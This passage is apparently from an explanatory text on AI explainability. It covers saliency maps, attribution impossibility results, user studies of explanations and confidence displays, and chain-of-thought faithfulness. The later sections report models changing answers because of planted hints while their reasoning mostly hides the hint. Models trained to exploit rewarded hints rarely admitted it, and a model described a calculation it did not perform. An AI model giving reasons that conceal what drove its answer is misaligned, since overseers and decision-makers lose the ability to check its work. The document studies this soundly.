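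Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative effects no longer resembled the original. A statistical comparison that included the signs of the effects could detect this change, though a person glancing at the picture might have missed it.

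In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". The networks memorised the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. In a hospital, a heatmap with the same flaw would look the same whether the model had learned from real diagnoses or randomly assigned ones.

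*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. It repeats the tests with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object when the network was trained and produced different heatmaps when the weights were random, so it passed, as simple gradients did. The original failure may have been partly due to the images, since outlining the object is also a reasonable explanation when a picture contains only one.

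According to the reply, a useful explanation does have to depend on the model, but the test may be too weak to rank the methods. Passing it does not show that a heatmap is correct. Grad-CAM's heatmaps change when the weights change, but they could still misrepresent what a trained network computed.

### Why attributions can mislead

Explanations can also differ when each is correct. For the applicant with $30,000 in savings, LIME gives savings no weight. If SHAP compares her with a single applicant who has $5,000, it gives savings 15 points. LIME estimates whether a little more money would help her, while SHAP explains why her score differs from the other applicant's. A loan officer who sees only "savings: 15 points" may wrongly advise her to save more. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues named such conflicts between methods the disagreement problem. Martens and colleagues warn that a company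 can also manipulate people by showing them only the explanations that suit it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that mistakes like the loan officer's are a general problem. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, it explains each feature as if that feature were alone.

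To see why these properties cause trouble, suppose that a model uses only savings. An applicant with $12,000 gets a score of 50, and the method compares her with an applicant who has $30,000 and a score of 40. Completeness requires savings to get 50 − 40 = 10 points. Two very different models could produce these scores:

- In one, the score rises as savings grow from $12,000 to $15,000, then falls to 40 by $30,000.
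- In the other, the score falls steadily from $12,000 onwards.

The explanation is the same for both models, even though more savings would help the applicant under the first and hurt her under the second. A zero can also mislead. If she is compared with someone who also has $12,000, savings get no points, even if another $1,000 would raise her score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

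The theorem concerns someone who uses only the explanation to decide whether a model has a certain property, such as a score that rises with savings. It says that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how reliably the person recognises models that have the property, and specificity is how reliably she recognises models that don't. Both describe the worst case, so her method must work for every model. A coin toss gets half of each kind right, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The theorem shows that no use of the explanation can guarantee a higher total.

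The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The methods give correct answers for linear models, which don't meet it.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on five data tables and three sets of images. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

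The experiments suggest that the theorem describes a practical problem, at least for SHAP and integrated gradients. They are weaker evidence about medical heatmaps because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, while a clinician looks at whole regions. They also did not test Grad-CAM.

### Clear explanations, confident misreadings

A faithful explanation can still lead people to a wrong conclusion. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Most participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models were simple enough for the researchers to know that every explanation was correct.

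For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could check one against the explanation, but the other went beyond it. For example, a bar chart showed how important each medical measurement was to the model overall. Participants could use it to check whether glucose was the most important measurement, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the chart did not show the direction of any effect.

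The easiest explanation was a map of how the prediction changed with two measurements. With it, 85% of participants judged the first kind of statement correctly, compared with 68% for the bar chart, 53% for a counterfactual and 50% for the full model. But participants with the map or the bar chart were worse at recognising what the explanation left out than those with the counterfactual, of whom only 39% did so. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four.

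People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart were also more confident than those who saw that it did not support one. Some of them may have relied on outside knowledge, since expecting a higher body mass index to raise the risk of diabetes is medically reasonable. That would still be a problem when inspecting the model, because people would be attributing their own criterion to it.

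The participants were lay people looking at charts, so the study does not directly explain what went wrong with the heatmaps. But a clinician could make a similar mistake by taking a highlighted X-ray as evidence that the model had found pneumonia, when the highlighting showed only which areas of the image the output was sensitive to.

### Using explanations to find faults

Rudin would avoid these problems by using readable models from the start. Defenders of post hoc explanations reply that these methods have exposed real faults in opaque models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded variables. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. Like the asthma rule, this pattern was true of the records but unsafe as a guide to treatment, because the predictions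 could become wrong if visiting habits changed. The same article discusses DeGrave and colleagues, who used heatmaps and other post hoc methods to expose misleading cues in models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays.

A developer can treat such a finding as a hypothesis and test it. If a heatmap highlights a hospital's watermark in the corner of an X-ray, she can remove the watermark, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes. This tests the model directly, so she does not have to trust the heatmap.

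Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing and calculate how much of it a developer needs. Suppose she changes one feature at random n times, within a range of width δ, and wants to detect any effect on the output of at least ε. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, then:

chance of detecting the effect = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

With a range of 0.05, an effect of 0.01 and L = 1, each trial has a 40% chance of revealing the effect. Five trials raise the chance to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and the test never reports an effect that does not exist. The number of runs needed rises steeply if several features have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the developer would need roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. A computer can complete these runs before the model reaches a hospital, but a clinician can't do them while a patient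 waits.

Developers could also have found the bias in Jabbour and colleagues' pneumonia model without a heatmap, by checking how often it reported pneumonia in people over 80 who didn't have it. Jabbour recommends careful validation of this kind before hospitals use a model. The heatmap could have helped developers choose which group to check, but they would still need many patients' records to confirm the problem.

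Martens and colleagues take a middle position in the current dispute. They consider explanations vital for some purposes, including improving models and correcting errors, but deny that adding one automatically makes a system transparent. Like Vaughan and Wallach, they judge an explanation by what its recipient needs to do with it. SHAP values might help an engineer debug a credit model but confuse an applicant the model rejected. A short counterfactual might suit the applicant better, though it could reveal the bank's confidential thresholds.

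They also distinguish between why a system refused someone credit and why that person is not creditworthy. An explanation of the model can answer only the first question, but people may read it as an answer to the second. Martens and colleagues write that users currently have to judge the quality of explanations themselves. They support legal proposals that would instead require developers to tell regulators in advance about the risks of their explanations.

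## Reasons and confidence given by a language model

A heatmap marks a region, but the clinician must work out what the model inferred from it. A language model can instead write its reasons in sentences and estimate the probability that its answer is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares these two kinds of help in three experiments with science and engineering students.

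### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Two of the experiments used puzzles in which the solver picks one of eight candidates to fill the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the first, 27 students solved up to 16 puzzles. For each puzzle, they answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation of that answer, and they could change their own answer after seeing each. The explanation was either a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles.

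The AI's explanations made the students slightly more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and after the explanation it was 48.8%. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 before, 3.61 after), then rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

An earlier version of the article called this a "persuasion paradox". The revised version drops the phrase and argues that the best kind of help depends on the task, a claim that fits the other two experiments better.

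The second experiment gave ten hard puzzles to 100 students in five groups of 20. One group had no help and was right 24.6% of the time. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or a probability for each of the eight options. The third experiment gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each group saw ChatGPT-5's answers, either alone or with its explanations, explanations based on a published study guide, or its probabilities. In both experiments, the researchers picked questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

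| Help given with the AI's answer | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: study-guide explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
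| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct a wrong answer, a student had to reject it and find the right one. On the puzzles, students with explanations did this in 13 of 80 cases, and students with probabilities did it in 30 of 80. A test across all four groups with AI help gave p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. If the form of help made no difference, differences at least this large among the groups would still appear in about one such experiment in eighteen.

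The two groups also saw different mistakes. The answers with explanations came from Claude, those with probabilities came from DCNet, and the researchers chose a separate set of puzzles for each. Claude's errors may simply have been harder to spot.

The difference, even if real, may have little to do with doubt. If the display gives option C 45% and option F 40%, a student who distrusts C knows to look at F next, whereas a student who reads only an argument for C may not learn about F. The students could not take such percentages literally, because nobody had calibrated DCNet's probabilities.

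Students who read the explanations answered the LSAT questions more accurately than every other group, and the differences were clearly significant. They were also the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. The evidence on corrected errors is less certain because the article reports the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a mistake.

In the earlier version, Cohen and colleagues suggested that written reasons suit verbal problems, while in visual problems a reader has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. ChatGPT-5 also wrote a sentence or two about every option, so students could compare its reasons for one answer with its remarks on the others. A reader can check a short logical argument against the question, much as people in the maze experiments could follow a highlighted route until it hit a wall. ChatGPT-5's probabilities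 were less useful because it usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability, whether or not it was right.

Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

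*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Participants were right 45.7% of the time before they read a language model's analysis and 57.5% afterwards. In a small share of cases, though, the analysis persuaded people to make a worse decision, and some participants wrote that they had deferred to it because it seemed to come from an expert.

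Cohen and colleagues also calculated the effect of a rule that removes the need for anyone to interpret the probabilities. It takes the AI's answer when the probabilities of the AI's top two options differ by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise keeps the student's. Applied to the puzzle answers of the students who had seen probabilities, the rule scored 69.5%, nine points more than the students themselves. Like the systems that refer a case when a conformal set has several answers, it uses the model's uncertainty to determine whether the model or a person decides. The rule has not yet been tested on a new group of people.

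### Marking uncertain words, steps or answers

A single probability cannot show which part of a long answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed uncertainty marks with 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four right and four wrong. Everyone read the same text and could open links or search the web before deciding.

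A quarter of the participants saw no marks. Another quarter saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram in which the model had split its answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

The word scores came from the probabilities that the model calculates for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. If a word has several pieces, the program averages the logarithms of their probabilities and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose the three pieces of "uncertainty" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The result is 0.74, so the display marks the word as 26% uncertain. This measures how predictable the wording was. A harmless word can therefore get a high uncertainty score because a synonym would have done just as well, while a false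 drug dose can get a low one if its wording was predictable.

People who saw marked words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without marks. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI's answer was correct or wrong, so accuracy did not improve. One possible reason is that a few red words made the rest of the text look reliable.

The diagram, by contrast, left agreement roughly unchanged but reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They still checked wrong answers more often than right ones, so the scores may have guided them somewhat.

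Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without leaving the page. But people may instead have treated the arguments for and against a claim as an independent check, when the same model had written the claim, the arguments and the scores. One participant did no checking because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

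No kind of mark made a significant difference to accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with the bar to 65.7% without marks. The confidence scores may partly explain this, because language models often give high confidence to wrong answers and the researchers deliberately kept such cases in. The groups also differed in both how uncertainty was calculated and how it was displayed, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the level of detail or to the difference between a diagram and coloured text.

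### What readers infer from the wording

Without a score, people have to judge from the text how far to trust an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measures how well they do this. The researchers recorded the probability a model gave to its chosen answer, then had the model write an explanation. Participants read the question and the explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the article's illustration, the model gives option C a probability of 46%, but the reader of its explanation puts the chance at 95%.

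The study involved 301 people and used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Participants tended to overestimate the accuracy of the models' answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than participants did, so the models contained some information about which answers were doubtful that did not reach participants.

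The questions make the first problem look worse than it is. The researchers chose them to cover the range from low to high model confidence, so the three models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to asking easier questions would naturally expect higher accuracy.

In a second experiment, the models' explanations began with phrases that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the phrase matched the model's probability, readers' estimates became more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's probabilities help predict its mistakes.

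*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows what happens when the reasons a model gives contain very little. In the task, a person tells an AI which of 24 similar-looking puzzle pieces to place but can't see which piece it picks. A phrase such as "the pink piece" may fit several. In the study, 210 people viewed recorded exchanges and said whether they would accept each placement.

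With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt to the messages for placements they knew to be wrong. With the revised messages, people accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

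A real system cannot reliably identify which of its placements are wrong. When the researchers put the hedges where the model's own uncertainty was highest, the benefit disappeared, and the hedges could do more harm than good. That uncertainty distinguished wrong placements from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUC of about 0.55), but people deferred to the hedges anyway. The red message about unusual apartments had the same advantage as the well-placed hedges, because the people who wrote it knew where the model would fail.

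The models could also have asked which piece the person meant. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

### Testing reasons with a planted hint

An explanation can help someone answer an LSAT question even if it is unrelated to how the model chose its answer, because the reader only needs the argument to be sound. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness, plausibility and faithfulness as separate qualities. Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to inspect the criterion the model used.

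Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Researchers cannot usually list everything that influenced an answer, so they add one influence themselves and look for it in the text. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, carried out the test as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
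3. If the answer changes to B, the researcher counts the hint as an influence.
4. A second model reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint switches 50 of 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 20 of those 50, the score is 20 / 50 = 40%. The other 150 answers don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

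A model may change a few of its answers to the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. With no options to choose from, the model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance.

The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers it had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues also trained models in a setting where using hints earned rewards. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

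Young tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and obtained 10,276 switched answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Model size had little effect on this rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its figure in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the increase to blunter hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

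Much depends on who does the marking. Young compared a single judging model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a procedure that first searched the reasoning for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models:

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
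| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by 43 points for the professor's opinion. The keyword search counted any mention of what the professor believed, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on it. If a model mentions the professor's view, says it will work the problem out independently and then gives the professor's answer, the keyword search would count that reasoning but the judge might not. Someone reading the reasoning has the same difficulty, because they can see that a factor came up but not how much it affected the answer.

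The person deciding may not see the reasoning at all, because many products show only the final answer. Young used a keyword search and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

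### Reasons without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, and the researcher knows what to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. The researchers asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave reasons each time. A person who saw only one of the answers would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

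Other researchers have compared the written steps with the calculations inside the network. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model's text gave 0.8 as an intermediate value. Analysis of its internal calculations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

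In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a simpler mismatch between Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum and its actual computation. To add 36 and 59, the model used one internal path to estimate the total and another to compute the last digit, 5, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

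The description is unfaithful because the model did a different calculation from the one it described, but checking the description would reveal no error because its arithmetic is correct. The shoppers who said they chose their stockings for the knit also gave a standard reason for such a choice. A language model learns from many texts in which people explain addition, and none of them describes what happens inside its network.

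Written reasoning can also look worse than the calculation behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites cases in which the written steps contained a mistake that the model later corrected without noting the correction. A reader who checked each step would find a faulty argument, even though the answer was correct.

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tended to be faithful on tasks the model could not do well without writing out the steps. On easier tasks, the text may largely not reflect how the model reaches its answer. The paper also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A loan recommendation may be one of the easier tasks, since a model can produce one without any visible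 steps.

Some researchers avoid the problem by computing the answer from the written steps. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the answer follows from the translated question, as CLIPPER's rules are for its predictions. But it doesn't explain why the model translated the question that way, and many questions, such as whether a caller's story is alarming, have no obvious translation into code.

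Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that unfaithful reasoning, which does not mirror the model's calculation, may still reveal a good deal about the model's behaviour. A decision owner such as a loan officer has good reason to investigate if the reasoning mentions an applicant's postcode, but she learns very little about whether the postcode mattered if the reasoning leaves it out.

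### Explanations for people who receive a decision

Unfaithful or unhelpful explanations can still change how people feel about a decision. The UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked in general, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

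On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who had read how the AI worked and to 4.33 among those who had read how it reached its recommendation.

The participants stood in for people affected by a decision, not for decision owners such as judges. A judge needs an explanation that exposes errors before the ruling, while a losing party needs to know whether an appeal is worth the trouble. The participants also responded to an imagined case, with no money or liberty at stake.

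The study did not test whether the extra trust was deserved. A sense of being treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts have good reason to treat people with respect, but a losing party cannot judge from respectful treatment whether the ruling is correct. Appeals are one of the main ways courts discover their mistakes, so an explanation that discourages them equally after sound and unsound rulings would leave more errors uncorrected. A follow-up study could give half the participants a ruling with a mistake that the explanation makes visible, then compare how many in each half would appeal.
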